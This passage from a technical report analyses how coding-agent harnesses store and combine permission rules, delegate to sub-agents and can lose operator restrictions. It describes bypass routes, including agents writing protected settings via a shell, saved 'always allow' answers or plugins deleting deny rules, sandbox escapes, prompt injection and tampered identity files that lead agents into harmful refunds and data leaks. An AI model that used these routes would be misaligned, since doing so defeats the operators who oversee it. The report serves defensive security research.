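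To look for gaps, they wrote seventeen more requests that avoided the protected names, hid a protected setting inside a larger change, or pressured the agent after a refusal. Without protection, the main model saved a protected value in 31 of 51 cases. With the check, it tried to save one in 33 of 98 cases and never succeeded. The only way they found around the check inside the tool was to turn on a shell.

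That exception is serious because many agents, including most coding agents, have a shell from the start. An operator whose agent needs a shell must also protect the settings file through the operating system.

### Whose files may widen the rules

Even if the agent cannot write to any permission file, the harness still has to combine rules from several sources. Joshi compares three ways of doing this, which differ in whose files can add permissions:

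| Policy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merge all sources | Simple, and a team's shared rules work at once | A project can grant itself permissions |
| Only the person's own files can widen | A stranger's project can only restrict the agent | Each user has to write or approve the shared rules again |
| Project files can widen after the user trusts the folder | Shared rules work after one decision | That decision activates all the project's allow rules |

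Suppose the data team keeps its allow rule for `send_report` in the project's shared file. If the harness merges all permission files, a new colleague can run the Friday report immediately, but a stranger's project could also bring its own allow rules. If the harness accepts allow rules only from personal files, the colleague has to approve each call or write a rule, and an unattended report would fail until the rule exists. With folder trust, the colleague accepts the folder once, but all the objections to the workspace-trust argument apply, particularly if trust also covers rules that someone adds later.

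Deny rules can safely come from any source, but allow rules add authority, and so do some other settings. Joshi lists several that a project file might contain, including extra folders, a more permissive default mode, sandbox options and environment settings. A harness that held back only the allow rules would still apply these.

Some vendors ignore certain project settings and apply others only after the user trusts the project. Claude Code waits for that trust before applying a shared project file's allow rules, extra folders and most environment settings. Since version 2.1.257, it has ignored the most permissive mode when a project file sets it; previously, any file could set that mode. OpenAI's Codex loads a project's configuration only after the user trusts the project. In VS Code, the program that runs local agents receives the user's own approvals for commands and web addresses but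 not a project's, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. However, a project's tool servers can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the folder.

Joshi suggests that when a harness imports settings from another product, it should apply the deny and ask rules immediately but show the allow rules as inactive until the user confirms them. This would preserve useful restrictions and give the user a chance to notice a rule that another agent had added.

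Letting only personal files widen the rules seems the safest of the three, but it assumes that only the user writes to them. GitHub's test of Copilot and Forever Security's test of Codex each changed a file in the user's own settings. Joshi therefore requires the harness to save a standing approval only in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. Codex partly meets this requirement. Its standard profile for working in a project keeps the project's Codex configuration folder read-only unless somebody overrides it, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

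Even if permission files are read-only to the agent, the harness can still write the rules. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) reports that an answer to a permission prompt can include changes that delete an operator's deny rules.

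## Deciding a request versus changing the rules

When the reporting agent tries to run a command that no rule covers, a person or service has to decide whether it runs. Deciding on one command is a smaller power than *administering* the policy, which means adding, changing or removing the rules for later calls. The data team might let an approval service decide on individual commands but not want it to change the rule that protects the secrets file.

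Older security software separates the power to decide a request from the power to change the rules. *When Answering Is Administering*, a November 2026 paper by Zeming Fei and colleagues, gives several examples. SELinux, a security system for Linux, has separate operations for asking for a decision and loading a new policy. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, lets users create a role only with permissions they already have.

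In coding agents, it is harder to keep deciding a request separate from changing the rules, because operators often let something else answer the permission prompts. In Claude Code, a plugin, a phone app or an application that embeds the agent can answer. Codex also lets a hook answer. OpenAI says users must review and trust any such hook that their administrators do not manage, but this requirement does not limit what the hook's answer can change.

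Fei and colleagues examined 70 tools that pass Claude Code's prompts to a phone, web page or chat. In 37, the remote side can send only a decision. In 25, it can also choose among rule changes that the harness or the tool suggests, and in five it can write its own rule changes. The researchers couldn't classify the other three.

### How "always allow" combines them

People want fewer permission prompts. TechRadar's *Anthropic gives Claude Code new 'auto mode'* reports that when Anthropic introduced an automatic approval mode in March 2026, it acknowledged that some developers were skipping permissions altogether. "Always allow", an older way to reduce interruptions, approves the current request and also writes a rule for later ones.

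If a user approves `npm test`, a command that runs a project's tests, and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule allowing every command that starts with those words. The rule applies in future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. For a command with several parts, one answer can save up to five rules. Anthropic offers these options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow, but this doesn't help an operator who lets a plugin answer instead of reading the prompt.

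When another party answers a permission prompt, Claude Code accepts rule changes along with the approval so that the party can choose "always allow". Anthropic documents that an approval does not override a matching deny rule. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code enforced deny rules on each call but did not properly check the rule changes sent with approvals, so a party trusted only to answer prompts could remove the operator's deny rules.

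### The denied set

Fei and colleagues define a policy R to work out which changes a harness can safely accept. R is a set of permission rules, each with a pattern for the calls it covers. A *reader* is any check that consults the policy and refuses some actions. The harness's permission check is one reader, and a sandbox can be another. The *denied set* M(R) contains every action that some reader refuses under R, together with the reader that refuses it. Ask rules add nothing to M(R), because the answering party can approve those calls itself.

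Let R₀ be the operator's policy at the start, and Rₜ the policy after t answers. The harness is safe if, whatever the answering parties send,

M(Rₜ) ⊇ M(R₀) for every t

Everything the operator originally denied stays denied. The denied set may grow, because extra restrictions do not violate the operator's own.

Anthropic's documented guarantee is weaker because it covers each call only under the current policy. Suppose that R₀ denies access to the secrets file, but the policy no longer contains that rule by the third answer. A request to read the file is then in M(R₀) but not in M(R₃). The harness allows the request, and no approval has overridden a deny rule because the rule is gone. Every decision can therefore satisfy the guarantee even though the run allows a request that R₀ denied.

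Deny rules create this problem because losing one grants permission. In a policy with only allow rules, losing a line could only restrict the agent further. Anthropic accounts for this elsewhere. It says that since November 2026, Claude Code has dropped a cloud session's allow rules if the session moves to another worker and cannot keep all its deny and ask rules. The user may have to answer more prompts, but the agent doesn't keep permissions after losing their exceptions.

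### Rules without authors

Claude Code stores each rule as a line of text without recording who wrote it. Theorem 1 in *When Answering Is Administering* gives the limit for such a harness. Let u be a proposed change and u(R) the policy after it. The harness is safe if and only if every change it accepts satisfies

M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R)

This must hold for every possible policy R if the harness checks only the change, but only for the current R if it also reads the current rules.

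This condition is enough because each accepted change either leaves the denied set unchanged or adds to it, so everything denied at the start stays denied.

The condition is also necessary, because a harness without authorship records cannot distinguish an operator's original policy from one that others have changed. Suppose the harness accepts a change that removes an action from the denied set of policy R. If R is the operator's original policy, the harness has permitted something the operator denied. It can rule this out only by refusing every such change.

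As a result, if the approval service blocks access to a folder during an audit, it cannot lift the block afterwards, even though it added the rule itself, because the harness has to treat the rule as one the data team may have written.

Reading the current rules helps a little. For example, if the team has denied access to a whole folder and also to one file inside it, deleting the rule for the file changes nothing. But checking whether the remaining rules cover a deleted one can be difficult. A program can do it quickly if the patterns use only one kind of wildcard, but with two or more the problem is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Claude Code's command rules use one kind of wildcard and its file path rules use three.

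A harness can avoid the hard cases by accepting a deletion only if a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. It must also check each set of settings that a later session might load separately, because a temporary rule cannot replace a permanent one. A filter that compared all the settings together lost an operator's restriction 238 times in 20,000 simulated runs.

The wording of a rule change does not reliably show its effect. Claude Code's own validator labels replacing the deny list as restrictive, presumably because the new list consists of deny rules. But the replacement removes every old rule that isn't in the new list. Of the nine kinds of rule change that the researchers tested, only replacing the deny list and deleting deny rules reduced what the permission check refused.

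Theorem 1 protects denials but not permission prompts. An added folder or a more permissive mode can leave every deny rule in force and still let later calls run without asking the user. To protect the prompts too, the harness must refuse any saved change that moves a call from "deny" to "ask" or "allow", or from "ask" to "allow".

### What authorship records add

If the harness records who wrote each rule, it can let the approval service lift its own audit block. Theorem 2 sets out how far this can go. Let R_c be the rules written by party c. The harness accepts a change from one party only if, for every other party c,

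M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c)

Each party can then remove its own restrictions but not anyone else's. Under this condition, the operator counts as one of the parties, so its original denials remain in effect.

The harness has to apply this test to each party's rules separately. The table shows how checking only the combined policy, and letting a party lift anything that only its own rules deny, would fail if a plugin added a copy of the team's rule on the secrets file.

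| Rules on the secrets file | Does the combined policy deny access? | Do the team's own rules deny access? |
|---|---|---|
| The team's rule | Yes | Yes |
| The team's rule and the plugin's copy | Yes | Yes |
| The plugin's copy | Yes | No |
| None | No | No |

A check on the combined policy finds no loss until the last row, and by then the plugin is deleting only its own rule. The separate check rejects the change that leads to the third row because the team's own rules would no longer deny access.

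The labels must also distinguish all the parties that need protection from each other. If the harness records only whether the operator wrote a rule, the operator's restrictions are safe, but a phone app might delete a rule that a security plugin added. The harness cannot prevent this while letting the plugin delete its own rule, because the app and the plugin have the same label.

Fei and colleagues also propose a simpler version that lets a party delete or replace only rules carrying its own label. This version refuses some harmless changes, but the harness never has to compare patterns, and it was about a hundred times faster in their tests. It seems the better choice for most harnesses, since a party rarely needs to delete or replace another party's rules.

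Labels also let a harness safely delete a plugin's rules when a user removes the plugin. Without labels, the harness could delete an identical rule that the operator wrote. Gemini CLI labels the rules that each extension contributes and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops.

### Saved answers and the order of rules

Replying "always" may be enough to weaken a deny rule, depending on what the harness saves and how it combines matching rules.

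Suppose the data team keeps its project in Git, which tracks versions of files. The team denies `git push`, which would publish the files to a shared server. On Friday the agent asks to run `git tag` to label the week's version, and someone answers "always". The harness saves an allow rule for every command that starts with `git`.

| Later command | Matching rules, oldest first | Deny always wins | Last match wins |
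|---|---|---|---|
| `git tag` | Saved allow | Runs | Runs |
| `git push` | Team's deny, saved allow | Refused | Runs |

In this example, the harness turned an answer about labels into a rule about all Git commands, then ranked that rule above the team's, although nobody had asked to publish anything. This can happen even if the operator gave the answer.

Theorem 3 covers both ways of combining rules by giving each rule a rank. The highest-ranked matching rule decides, and deny wins a tie. "Deny always wins" is then the case where all ranks are equal, and "last match wins" the case where newer rules rank higher. Let D be the set of ranks of the operator's deny rules, πₖ the rank of the k-th saved answer, and g(c) the set of calls that the harness allows after an "always" answer to call c. Saving answers is safe for every operator's policy if and only if

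πₖ ≤ min D for every k, or g(c) = {c} for every c

To keep a saved answer from overriding an operator's deny rule, the harness must either rank saved answers no higher than any deny rule or save only the exact call that the party approved. A saved rule that ranks no higher than the deny rules can't overrule them. If it covers only the approved call, it can't affect any call that the operator denied, because the harness would have refused such a call without asking. If neither condition holds, the saved rule covers some other call and outranks some deny rule, which an operator might have used to block that call.

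Fei and colleagues tested this in 5,000 random runs for each way of combining rules, with six "always" answers per run. The table gives the number of runs that lost one of the operator's restrictions.

| How the harness combines rules | Saves every command with the same first word | Saves only the approved command | Saves the first word, ranked below deny rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny always wins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
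| Last match wins | 2,567 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest priority wins | 2,591 | 0 | 0 |

The failure rates of about half depend on how the researchers generated the rules, so they don't predict how often real users would lose a restriction. The failure rates of zero matter more. An exhaustive search of a much smaller model, covering 12,096 combinations, found losses in all 8,946 that are unsafe under the theorem and in none of the other 3,150.

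In version 1.19 of opencode, an open-source coding agent, the last matching rule applied, and a saved answer to a permission request could override a deny rule. The project describes its permission system as a usability feature, not a security boundary, but its development branch has since adopted a safe way of saving answers.

Gemini CLI ranks rules by priority, and answers saved for future sessions get a priority of 950. The theorem therefore predicts that a user's deny rule will hold at 950 or above and can fail below that. In the tests, the rule failed at 949 and held at 950. Operators who let Gemini CLI save answers can protect their deny rules by giving them a priority of at least 950.

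### A sandbox that reads the same rules

The "deny always wins" rule protects Claude Code's permission check but not necessarily its sandbox. Claude Code builds the sandbox's limits partly from the permission rules. For network access, the sandbox lets commands contact only the hosts listed in allow rules.

Suppose the data team's agent may not contact outside hosts from the shell, and the answer to a permission request is then saved as a rule that lets the agent fetch pages from an exchange-rate site. The permission check still refuses everything it refused before, but the sandbox now lets shell commands contact that site too, so M(R) has shrunk. Recording who added each rule would not help, because one party's allow rule lifts the sandbox's restriction for everyone. The harness has to refuse the new rule, save it only where the sandbox doesn't read it, or take the sandbox's list of allowed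 hosts from settings that no answer can change.

Three of the ten systems in the study have a second reader like this. In Codex, a command can leave the sandbox if allow rules match every part of it. In all six test runs, a saved allow rule let a later command run outside the sandbox, although Codex still refused the command the operator had forbidden. When the answering party approved the same command only once, the command stayed inside the sandbox.

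Sharing rules also means one fault can disable both protections. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) describes a bug in which Claude Code discarded file rules with parentheses in their paths, and the sandbox ignored them too. Folders that should have been read-only were writable until Anthropic fixed the bug in September 2026.

### Thirteen designs in ten systems

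Fei and colleagues argue that three facts largely determine whether a design protects the operator: what another party may change, how each reader combines rules, and whether the harness records who wrote them. They read the source code of fourteen agent systems and excluded five in which only the operator can answer prompts. They then added Progent, a research system for controlling agents' privileges, and found thirteen relevant designs in the resulting ten systems.

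| Design | What another party can change | Operator's restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, organisation-managed rules | Nothing | Kept |
| Claude Code, an unused session-only mode | Additions for one session | Kept |
| Gemini CLI, extensions | Their own labelled deny and ask rules | Kept |
| Progent | Changes that a solver proves to be narrower | Kept |
| VS Code's Copilot agent | Allow rules, with deny always winning | Kept |
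| Codex, saved answers | Allow rules, with the strictest match winning | Kept by the permission check, lost in the sandbox |
| opencode 1.19, saved answers | Allow rules, with the last match winning | Lost |
| Gemini CLI, saved answers | Allow rules at priority 950 | Lost for deny rules below 950 |
| Claude Code, ordinary answers | User, project and session rules | Lost |
| Goose, connected applications | A tool's permission level | Lost |
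| Copilot SDK, host applications | The set of denied rules | Lost |
| DeepSeek Harness, plugins | The approval service | Lost |
| Koishi, plugins | The code that checks permissions | Lost |

The predictions were right for all thirteen designs. The researchers ran nine of them and checked the other four against source code or a policy model. For five designs, in Gemini CLI, Codex, opencode and Goose, they wrote down the prediction and the success criterion before running anything.

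The perfect score is not very surprising, because the theorems are proved. If the three facts were read correctly from the source code, a prediction could be wrong only if the model had left something out, so the score is good evidence that it left out nothing important in these systems. The threshold in Gemini CLI is the most convincing result, because a vague theory could not have predicted an exact number. The table does not give a failure rate for agents in general, because the researchers chose systems in which other parties have some influence over permissions.

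### One check for every answer

Claude Code handles answers from different sources in different ways, but one shared step applies and saves the rule changes from all of them. Fei and colleagues put a validator there so it also covers any source Anthropic adds later. The validator blocks any change that deletes or replaces a deny rule, or adds an allow rule that the sandbox reads. Other "always allow" answers still work.

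If the validator rejects a change, it rejects the whole answer, because the party gave its approval only together with that change. The call then fails with an error or goes to the operator's own prompt, depending on where the answer came from. In 42 test runs with this version, the operator's rules and the sandbox's limits held every time.

The researchers also simulated seven possible filters over the same 20,000 random runs, in which three parties could work together against the operator. Claude Code's existing filter lost a restriction in more than half the runs. A filter that protected only the deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third. The four filters that followed the theorems lost no restrictions, and each took at most 1.2 milliseconds per decision.

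Systems that let plugins replace the code that makes decisions can be fixed by making that code read-only to plugins. This worked in both DeepSeek Harness and Koishi.

The validator should break very few plugins. The researchers fetched 2,227 from Anthropic's community marketplace:

| Plugins that | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contain any hook | 714 | 32.1% |
| Contain a hook that can answer a prompt | 253 | 11.4% |
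| Contain a hook specifically for permission requests | 23 | 1.0% |
| Send policy changes | 2 | 0.1% |

Those two plugins choose among changes that Claude Code suggests. Both would keep working, because in the tests the suggested changes lasted for only one session. Banning other parties from answering requests would have broken far more, including security plugins that block dangerous calls. The disruption may be greater outside the marketplace. Of the 70 tools that relay prompts, 30 can send some kind of rule change, and for some of their users, an "always allow" answer affecting the sandbox would no longer last beyond the session.

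### Limits of the repair and protection until then

The researchers tested the validator by modifying their own copies of Claude Code on Linux. They expect the results to hold on macOS, where the sandbox works differently but the code that applies changes is the same. The validator checks only changes that arrive with an answer to a permission request. It would not stop an agent from editing a settings file directly, and it doesn't cover other files that influence later decisions, such as hook configurations and tool server settings.

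The theory also assumes that a deny rule applies to every decision while it exists, but this is not always true. Anthropic documents that an installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, a mod cannot do this if the machine has organisation-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Without either, protecting the rule from deletion would not guarantee that it is enforced.

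The newest Claude Code release that Fei and colleagues tested in November 2026 still had the flaw. Until Anthropic adds a check like theirs, they advise operators to keep deny rules in the organisation-managed tier or in a settings file passed at launch, because no answer to a permission request can change either. Operators should also restrict the sandbox's network access to hosts listed in the managed settings.

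The data team could move its rule on the secrets file there and leave `send_report` where it is. It should also keep Claude Code up to date. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) lists a June 2026 fix for a bug that sometimes stopped organisation-managed permission rules from applying.

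## Role definitions and delegation rules for sub-agents

The data team's deny rule on the secrets file also covers the reviewer, the sub-agent that checks each Friday's draft, because Claude Code applies a session's deny rules to its sub-agents. But no rule stops the reviewer from sending email or changing files. The team relies on the reviewer's role definition file to prevent both. A small edit to that file can give the reviewer abilities that nobody approved, even though the session gains no new tool.

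### What a role file holds

In Claude Code, the text below a role file's header becomes the sub-agent's system prompt, and the sub-agent does not receive Claude Code's usual one. The header can have nearly twenty fields. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the author has to fill in only two, a name and a description of when to delegate to the role. These optional fields have the most effect on what the sub-agent may do:

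| Optional field | What it sets | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The tools the sub-agent may use | It gets every tool available to sub-agents |
| Denied tools | Tools to take away | It loses none |
| Permission mode | How often the harness stops to ask | It uses the main agent's mode |
| Tool servers | MCP servers for this role | It gets no extra servers |
| Hooks | Scripts that check this role's tool calls | Only the session's own hooks run |
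| Memory | A folder for notes between sessions | It keeps no notes |

Leaving out the tool list matters most because the sub-agent then gets the shell, the file-editing tools and all the MCP tools of the main conversation. A reviewer without a list could therefore call `send_report`.

Misspelling a field name has the same effect as leaving the field out, because Claude Code ignores names it does not recognise and shows no error. If the tool list field were misspelled, the reviewer would get every tool. Since version 2.1.296 the debug log has listed unrecognised fields, but somebody has to look there. Claude Code is stricter about the entries in the list, and usually refuses to start the sub-agent if none of them matches an available tool. A harness could also refuse to start a sub-agent whose definition contains an unknown field.

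Turning on the memory field also gives a sub-agent the tools for writing and editing files, so that it can keep notes. This is easy to overlook because the field sounds harmless. A reviewer sub-agent whose tool list contains only reading and searching tools would then also have tools for changing files, although the session's permission rules would still apply to them.

### Which role file applies

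If several files define a role with the same name, Claude Code uses the one from the highest-priority settings tier. The tiers rank in the same order as for single-value settings, with plugins last. Claude Code reads the role's name from the file's header, so a file with any filename can define a role called `reviewer`.

Claude Code merges permission rules from all tiers, but not role files. If a team member keeps a read-only reviewer in the user tier and somebody adds a role with the same name to the project folder, Claude Code uses the project's version, and none of the limits in the personal file apply. A project can also replace Explore, a built-in read-only role for searching code, by defining its own role with that name. An organisation that wants everyone to use the same reviewer has to put it in the managed tier.

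Two files in the same project folder can also share a name. Claude Code then loads whichever the file system returns first, so two colleagues with identical folders might get different reviewers. Its setup check reports such duplicates.

An edited role file usually takes effect at the next delegation, but some changes take effect only after a restart, for example if the folder for role files did not exist when the session began.

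### Small edits to the reviewer

Each of these edits would widen what the agents in the example can do:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delete the reviewer's tool list | The reviewer can run commands, change files and call `send_report` |
| Add a project role with the reviewer's name | The reporting agent gives the draft to a sub-agent with different instructions and tools |
| Give the reviewer a mode that accepts file edits | The harness stops asking before many of the reviewer's edits, if it has editing tools |
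| Remove the delegation rule | The reporting agent can start other roles, including a built-in one with every tool available to sub-agents |

The edits don't change which tools the session has. A harness that pins tool definitions or compares schemas would report nothing, because `send_report` is unchanged and the edits only let more agents call it. The team's allow rule applies to the whole session, so a call from the reviewer would go through without a prompt.

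A harness could also pin role files, as Breen proposed for other configuration. Comparing what the old and new versions permit would be more informative. Deleting the tool list shortens the file, so a person skimming the change could easily take it for a simplification.

A deny rule blocks only the roles it names, so it does not cover a role that somebody adds later. A list of permitted roles in the main agent's definition excludes later additions, but Claude Code applies such a list only to an agent that runs as the main session. If a sub-agent's definition contains one, Claude Code ignores the list and lets the sub-agent start other roles too. By default, sub-agents can start further sub-agents up to three layers below the main conversation. The reviewer does not need to do this, and the team can prevent it by leaving the tool for starting sub-agents off the reviewer's tool list.

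### Roles that come with a plugin

When a role comes from a plugin, Claude Code ignores the role's hooks, tool servers and permission mode. Anthropic's only explanation is "security reasons". A likely concern is that someone who installs a plugin to get a reviewer may not expect it to start programs or remove permission prompts.

Plugins can still run programs despite the restriction, because a plugin's author can supply hooks and servers as parts of the plugin itself, and these apply whenever the plugin is on. A user can also copy the role file into a project or personal folder, where Claude Code accepts all three fields. The restriction's main benefit is probably that a plugin cannot loosen the permission mode through a role file, where few people would look for such a change.

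Ignoring a hook can also remove a limit. In one of Anthropic's examples, a role that may only read from a database has a shell, and a hook blocks commands that would change data. If this role came from a plugin, the sub-agent would keep the shell but lose the hook. Claude Code also skips the hooks in a project's role if the user has not trusted the folder, but it still runs the sub-agent. It would be safer to refuse to start a role whose checks cannot run.

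### Attenuation

*Attenuation* is the principle that delegated authority may shrink at each step and never grow. Let A(x) be the set of tool calls that the harness runs for agent x without asking a person. If agent a starts sub-agent b, attenuation requires

A(b) ⊆ A(a)

This matters because an agent can often get something done by asking a sub-agent to do it. Let b₁, b₂ and so on be the sub-agents that a may start. Everything that a can bring about, alone or through them, is

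Reach(a) = A(a) ∪ Reach(b₁) ∪ Reach(b₂) ∪ …

If attenuation holds at every step, each set on the right lies inside A(a), so Reach(a) = A(a). An operator can then judge the reporting agent by its own permissions. Otherwise the operator has to read every role the agent may start, and every role those sub-agents may start in turn.

Claude Code does not always follow the principle. A role can connect to a tool server that the main agent lacks, and Anthropic recommends this to keep the server's tool descriptions out of the main conversation. Since version 2.1.238, a project's role can add a new server this way only after the user trusts the folder that holds the role file.

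A role can also set a looser permission mode than the main agent's. If the main agent runs in the ordinary mode, which asks before file edits, a role can set the sub-agent to accept them automatically. Since version 2.1.267, a sub-agent gets the most permissive mode only if the main agent has it too. If the main agent accepts edits automatically, Claude Code ignores a stricter mode in the role file. A team that wants a read-only reviewer should therefore restrict the reviewer's tools rather than rely on its mode.

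A permission granted for a sub-agent can also extend to its parent. When a background sub-agent needs permission, Claude Code shows the prompt in the main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main agent. A user who meant only to let the reviewer finish one job may have given the reporting agent the same permission.

### What sub-agents inherit in practice

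*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems and tests which operating-system protections the agents have. Ring 0 is the processor mode with the most privileges. The researchers ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in fresh containers without internet access, each in three permission modes and all using the same model. In one experiment, they checked whether a sub-agent could write files outside the project's workspace.

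The sub-agent had the tested permission exactly when its parent did, in all 45 runs across nine combinations of tool and mode. The test covers only one kind of authority, and with five runs per combination it could have missed a rare exception. But three vendors built these harnesses separately, and none of the harnesses reduced this permission when an agent delegated a task.

Full inheritance satisfies attenuation, because A(b) = A(a) implies A(b) ⊆ A(a). It still breaks *least privilege*, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task needs. The reviewer needs only to read and search, but if it inherited everything from the reporting agent, it could also send email. An attacker could then use a prompt injection in the draft to send email through either agent.

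Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, state the missing condition formally. Let ρ(b) be the role of sub-agent b, and τ(ρ(b)) the set of tools and other resources that the operator authorises for that role. The sub-agent's access must stay within τ(ρ(b)). They also propose that a parent may not grant anything it does not itself hold. Together the two conditions require

A(b) ⊆ A(a) ∩ τ(ρ(b))

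One paper reports that OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, gave sub-agents every tool except four for managing sessions, whatever their role. A sub-agent meant for one small job could therefore use the shell. The problem also appeared with models from five other vendors, which is expected if the harness never checks the role. The paper proposes a registry that records a sub-agent's permissions when it starts, checks every later call against them and doesn't allow them to be changed.

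The harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined differ in what a sub-agent inherits from its parent. Hermes, an open-source agent, gives a sub-agent only tools that its parent also has, and removes six tools, including those for delegating further and writing to memory. In OpenCode, a sub-agent inherits its parent's deny rules and rules about folders outside the project, and gets its other permissions from its own role.

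A sub-agent that inherits only its parent's denials can end up with broader permissions than its parent. Suppose the reporting agent must ask before running a shell command, but another role in the project allows shell commands. OpenCode would pass the reporting agent's denials to a sub-agent in that role, but not the requirement to ask, so the sub-agent could run a command that its parent could not run without asking. This matters mainly to operators who have added their own rules, because OpenCode allows most actions inside a project by default.

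| What the sub-agent gets | Example | Always within the parent's authority? | Limited to its task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as its parent | Writing outside the workspace in the Ring-0 tests | Yes | No |
| Nearly all tools, whatever its role | OpenClaw | Not guaranteed | No |
| Its role's permissions, minus the parent's denials | OpenCode | No | Only if the role is narrow |
| Tools that its parent also has | Hermes | Yes, as far as tools are concerned | Only if the parent selects few tools |

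A check made when a sub-agent starts can also become out of date. According to Cai and colleagues, an OpenClaw sub-agent works from a copy of the information its parent had at the start. If the user later withdraws an instruction, the parent receives the update but the sub-agent keeps following the old instruction. They suggest a shared log of withdrawn information that sub-agents must check before acting. They also found that one OpenClaw sub-agent could stop another started by the same parent, because the harness did not check who was allowed to stop it. They propose requiring the parent's confirmation.

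### Who wrote the task

A sub-agent in Claude Code usually starts without the earlier conversation. The main agent writes it a message describing the task. This message can mix what the user asked for, what the main agent decided and what the main agent read in a file, and the sub-agent cannot reliably tell them apart.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that harnesses present delegated tasks as user messages, which can mislead both sub-agents and automatic permission reviewers about what the user authorised.

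Attenuation does not solve this, because the sub-agent can stay within its permissions and still act on a stranger's behalf. This is another confused deputy problem. The harness no longer has a record of where the text came from, much as Claude Code stores permission rules without recording who wrote them, and a later check cannot recover that information. A harness could label each part of a delegated task with its source and accept only the user's own messages as evidence of consent.

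Anthropic limits some of the consequences in Claude Code. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval of a pending permission prompt, and it cannot change a sub-agent's permission settings. When a sub-agent reports back, the harness adds a header that labels the report as carrying no authority from the user. It also scans the report and marks text that imitates Claude Code's own messages. The scan does not judge whether the report is malicious, so the ordinary permission checks still have to stop a harmful call.

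*Ring-0 by Default* tested these labels with a sub-agent's report that contained a false sender label. Claude Code and Gemini CLI reformatted the report so that the false label could not pass for a real one. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so the real and false labels looked the same. The fix is to encode the report so that nothing in it can imitate the harness's label. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the false label affected what the parent did next.

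### Identity and rule files in OpenClaw

OpenClaw defines its main agent's role in several text files, which it loads at the start of every session. They describe the agent's character and values, its owner and its working rules, and the agent updates them as it learns. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) calls them the agent's identity files and tests what happens when somebody alters them.

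The researchers connected OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe accounts that they controlled, with Stripe in test mode. They chose twelve harmful outcomes, such as sending a medical record to the wrong person or refunding every recent payment. They tested each model on 88 cases. Twelve had no altered files, 26 had altered identity files, and the rest had altered memory or skills. One prompt was meant to get the agent to change a file, and a request in a later session gave it a chance to act on the change. The researchers ran each case five times and counted a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

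| Model | Harmful actions with unaltered files | Harmful actions in the identity file cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 64.3% |

The agent needed no new tool in any of the identity file cases, because it could already send email and issue refunds. In one case, the altered file listed an outsider's address as the owner's backup location. The agent still treated the data as sensitive, but it treated the address as one the owner had approved. OpenClaw did not check whether the owner had made or approved the change.

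Security researchers wrote the cases by hand to be plausible, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary users would suffer such harm. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The models differed widely, but even Opus 4.6, the most resistant, took harmful actions more than three times as often in the identity file cases.

Wang and colleagues then tested some defences. With Sonnet 4.5, adding cautious principles to the rule file reduced harmful actions in the identity file cases from 85.4% to 49.2%. A checklist the agent had to go through before acting reduced them to 9.2%. They also told the agents not to change their identity and memory files without the owner's approval. Across the four models, this cut malicious edits from 87.0% of attempts to 5.0%, but legitimate updates also fell, from 100% to about 6%.

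According to the paper, an agent that learns by rewriting its own files cannot easily be protected from bad edits to them. The experiment supports this for current models that have to tell good edits from bad ones by themselves. But it probably overstates the harm done by asking the owner, since an update awaiting approval is only delayed. The protection was also only an instruction to the model, and a harness could enforce the same rule in code.

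### Flexible delegation or fixed roles

One argument for flexible delegation is that nobody knows in advance how a large task will divide. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate sub-agent to verify each problem it finds, so the number of sub-agents depends on the draft. Sub-agents also keep long search results and logs out of the main conversation. Claude Code can also start a *fork*, a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation and so needs no background explanation. A fork costs less than a new sub-agent for tasks that need the same context.

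A fork also gets exactly the same tools as its parent, which is convenient but gives up least privilege. Claude Code has let the main agent start forks on its own by default since version 2.1.302, and since an earlier version in interactive terminal sessions. If the data team writes its delegation rule as a deny rule, the rule has to name forks as well as roles.

Fixed roles are easier to approve because the operator can read them before the work begins. Mistral Vibe, another harness in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, lets an agent delegate only to roles that carry a sub-agent label. At the time of the study, only the role for exploring code had that label. But a fixed role may lack a tool that an unusual task needs. The task then fails, or the operator adds the tool and forgets to remove it, which leaves every later sub-agent in that role with more authority than it needs.

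A harness could let an agent start any number of sub-agents and write new instructions for each, but give each one only permissions that both its parent and an approved role have. This seems the best default, because most of the benefits of delegation come from dividing up the work, and few require a sub-agent to have more authority.

Strict attenuation has a drawback when an operator wants to separate duties. Suppose a coordinating agent should never send email itself but may ask a mail sub-agent to do so. Under strict attenuation, the coordinator can delegate the mail permission only if it holds that permission, so it must have a tool that the operator wanted to keep from it. Claude Code's role-specific servers avoid this, and a mail sub-agent that can write only to one address may well be safer than a coordinator with a general mail tool. But the coordinator can still cause email to be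 sent, so the operator should treat the sub-agent's permissions as part of what the coordinator can do when approving the delegation rule.

The data team needs little flexibility because the reviewer does the same job every Friday. The team would lose almost nothing by using a fixed reviewer with a short tool list and limiting the list of permitted roles to that reviewer.

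## Keeping definitions and permissions out of reach

The data team's rules protect the team only if something checks every call against them and the agent cannot change the rules or the checker. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out both requirements for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

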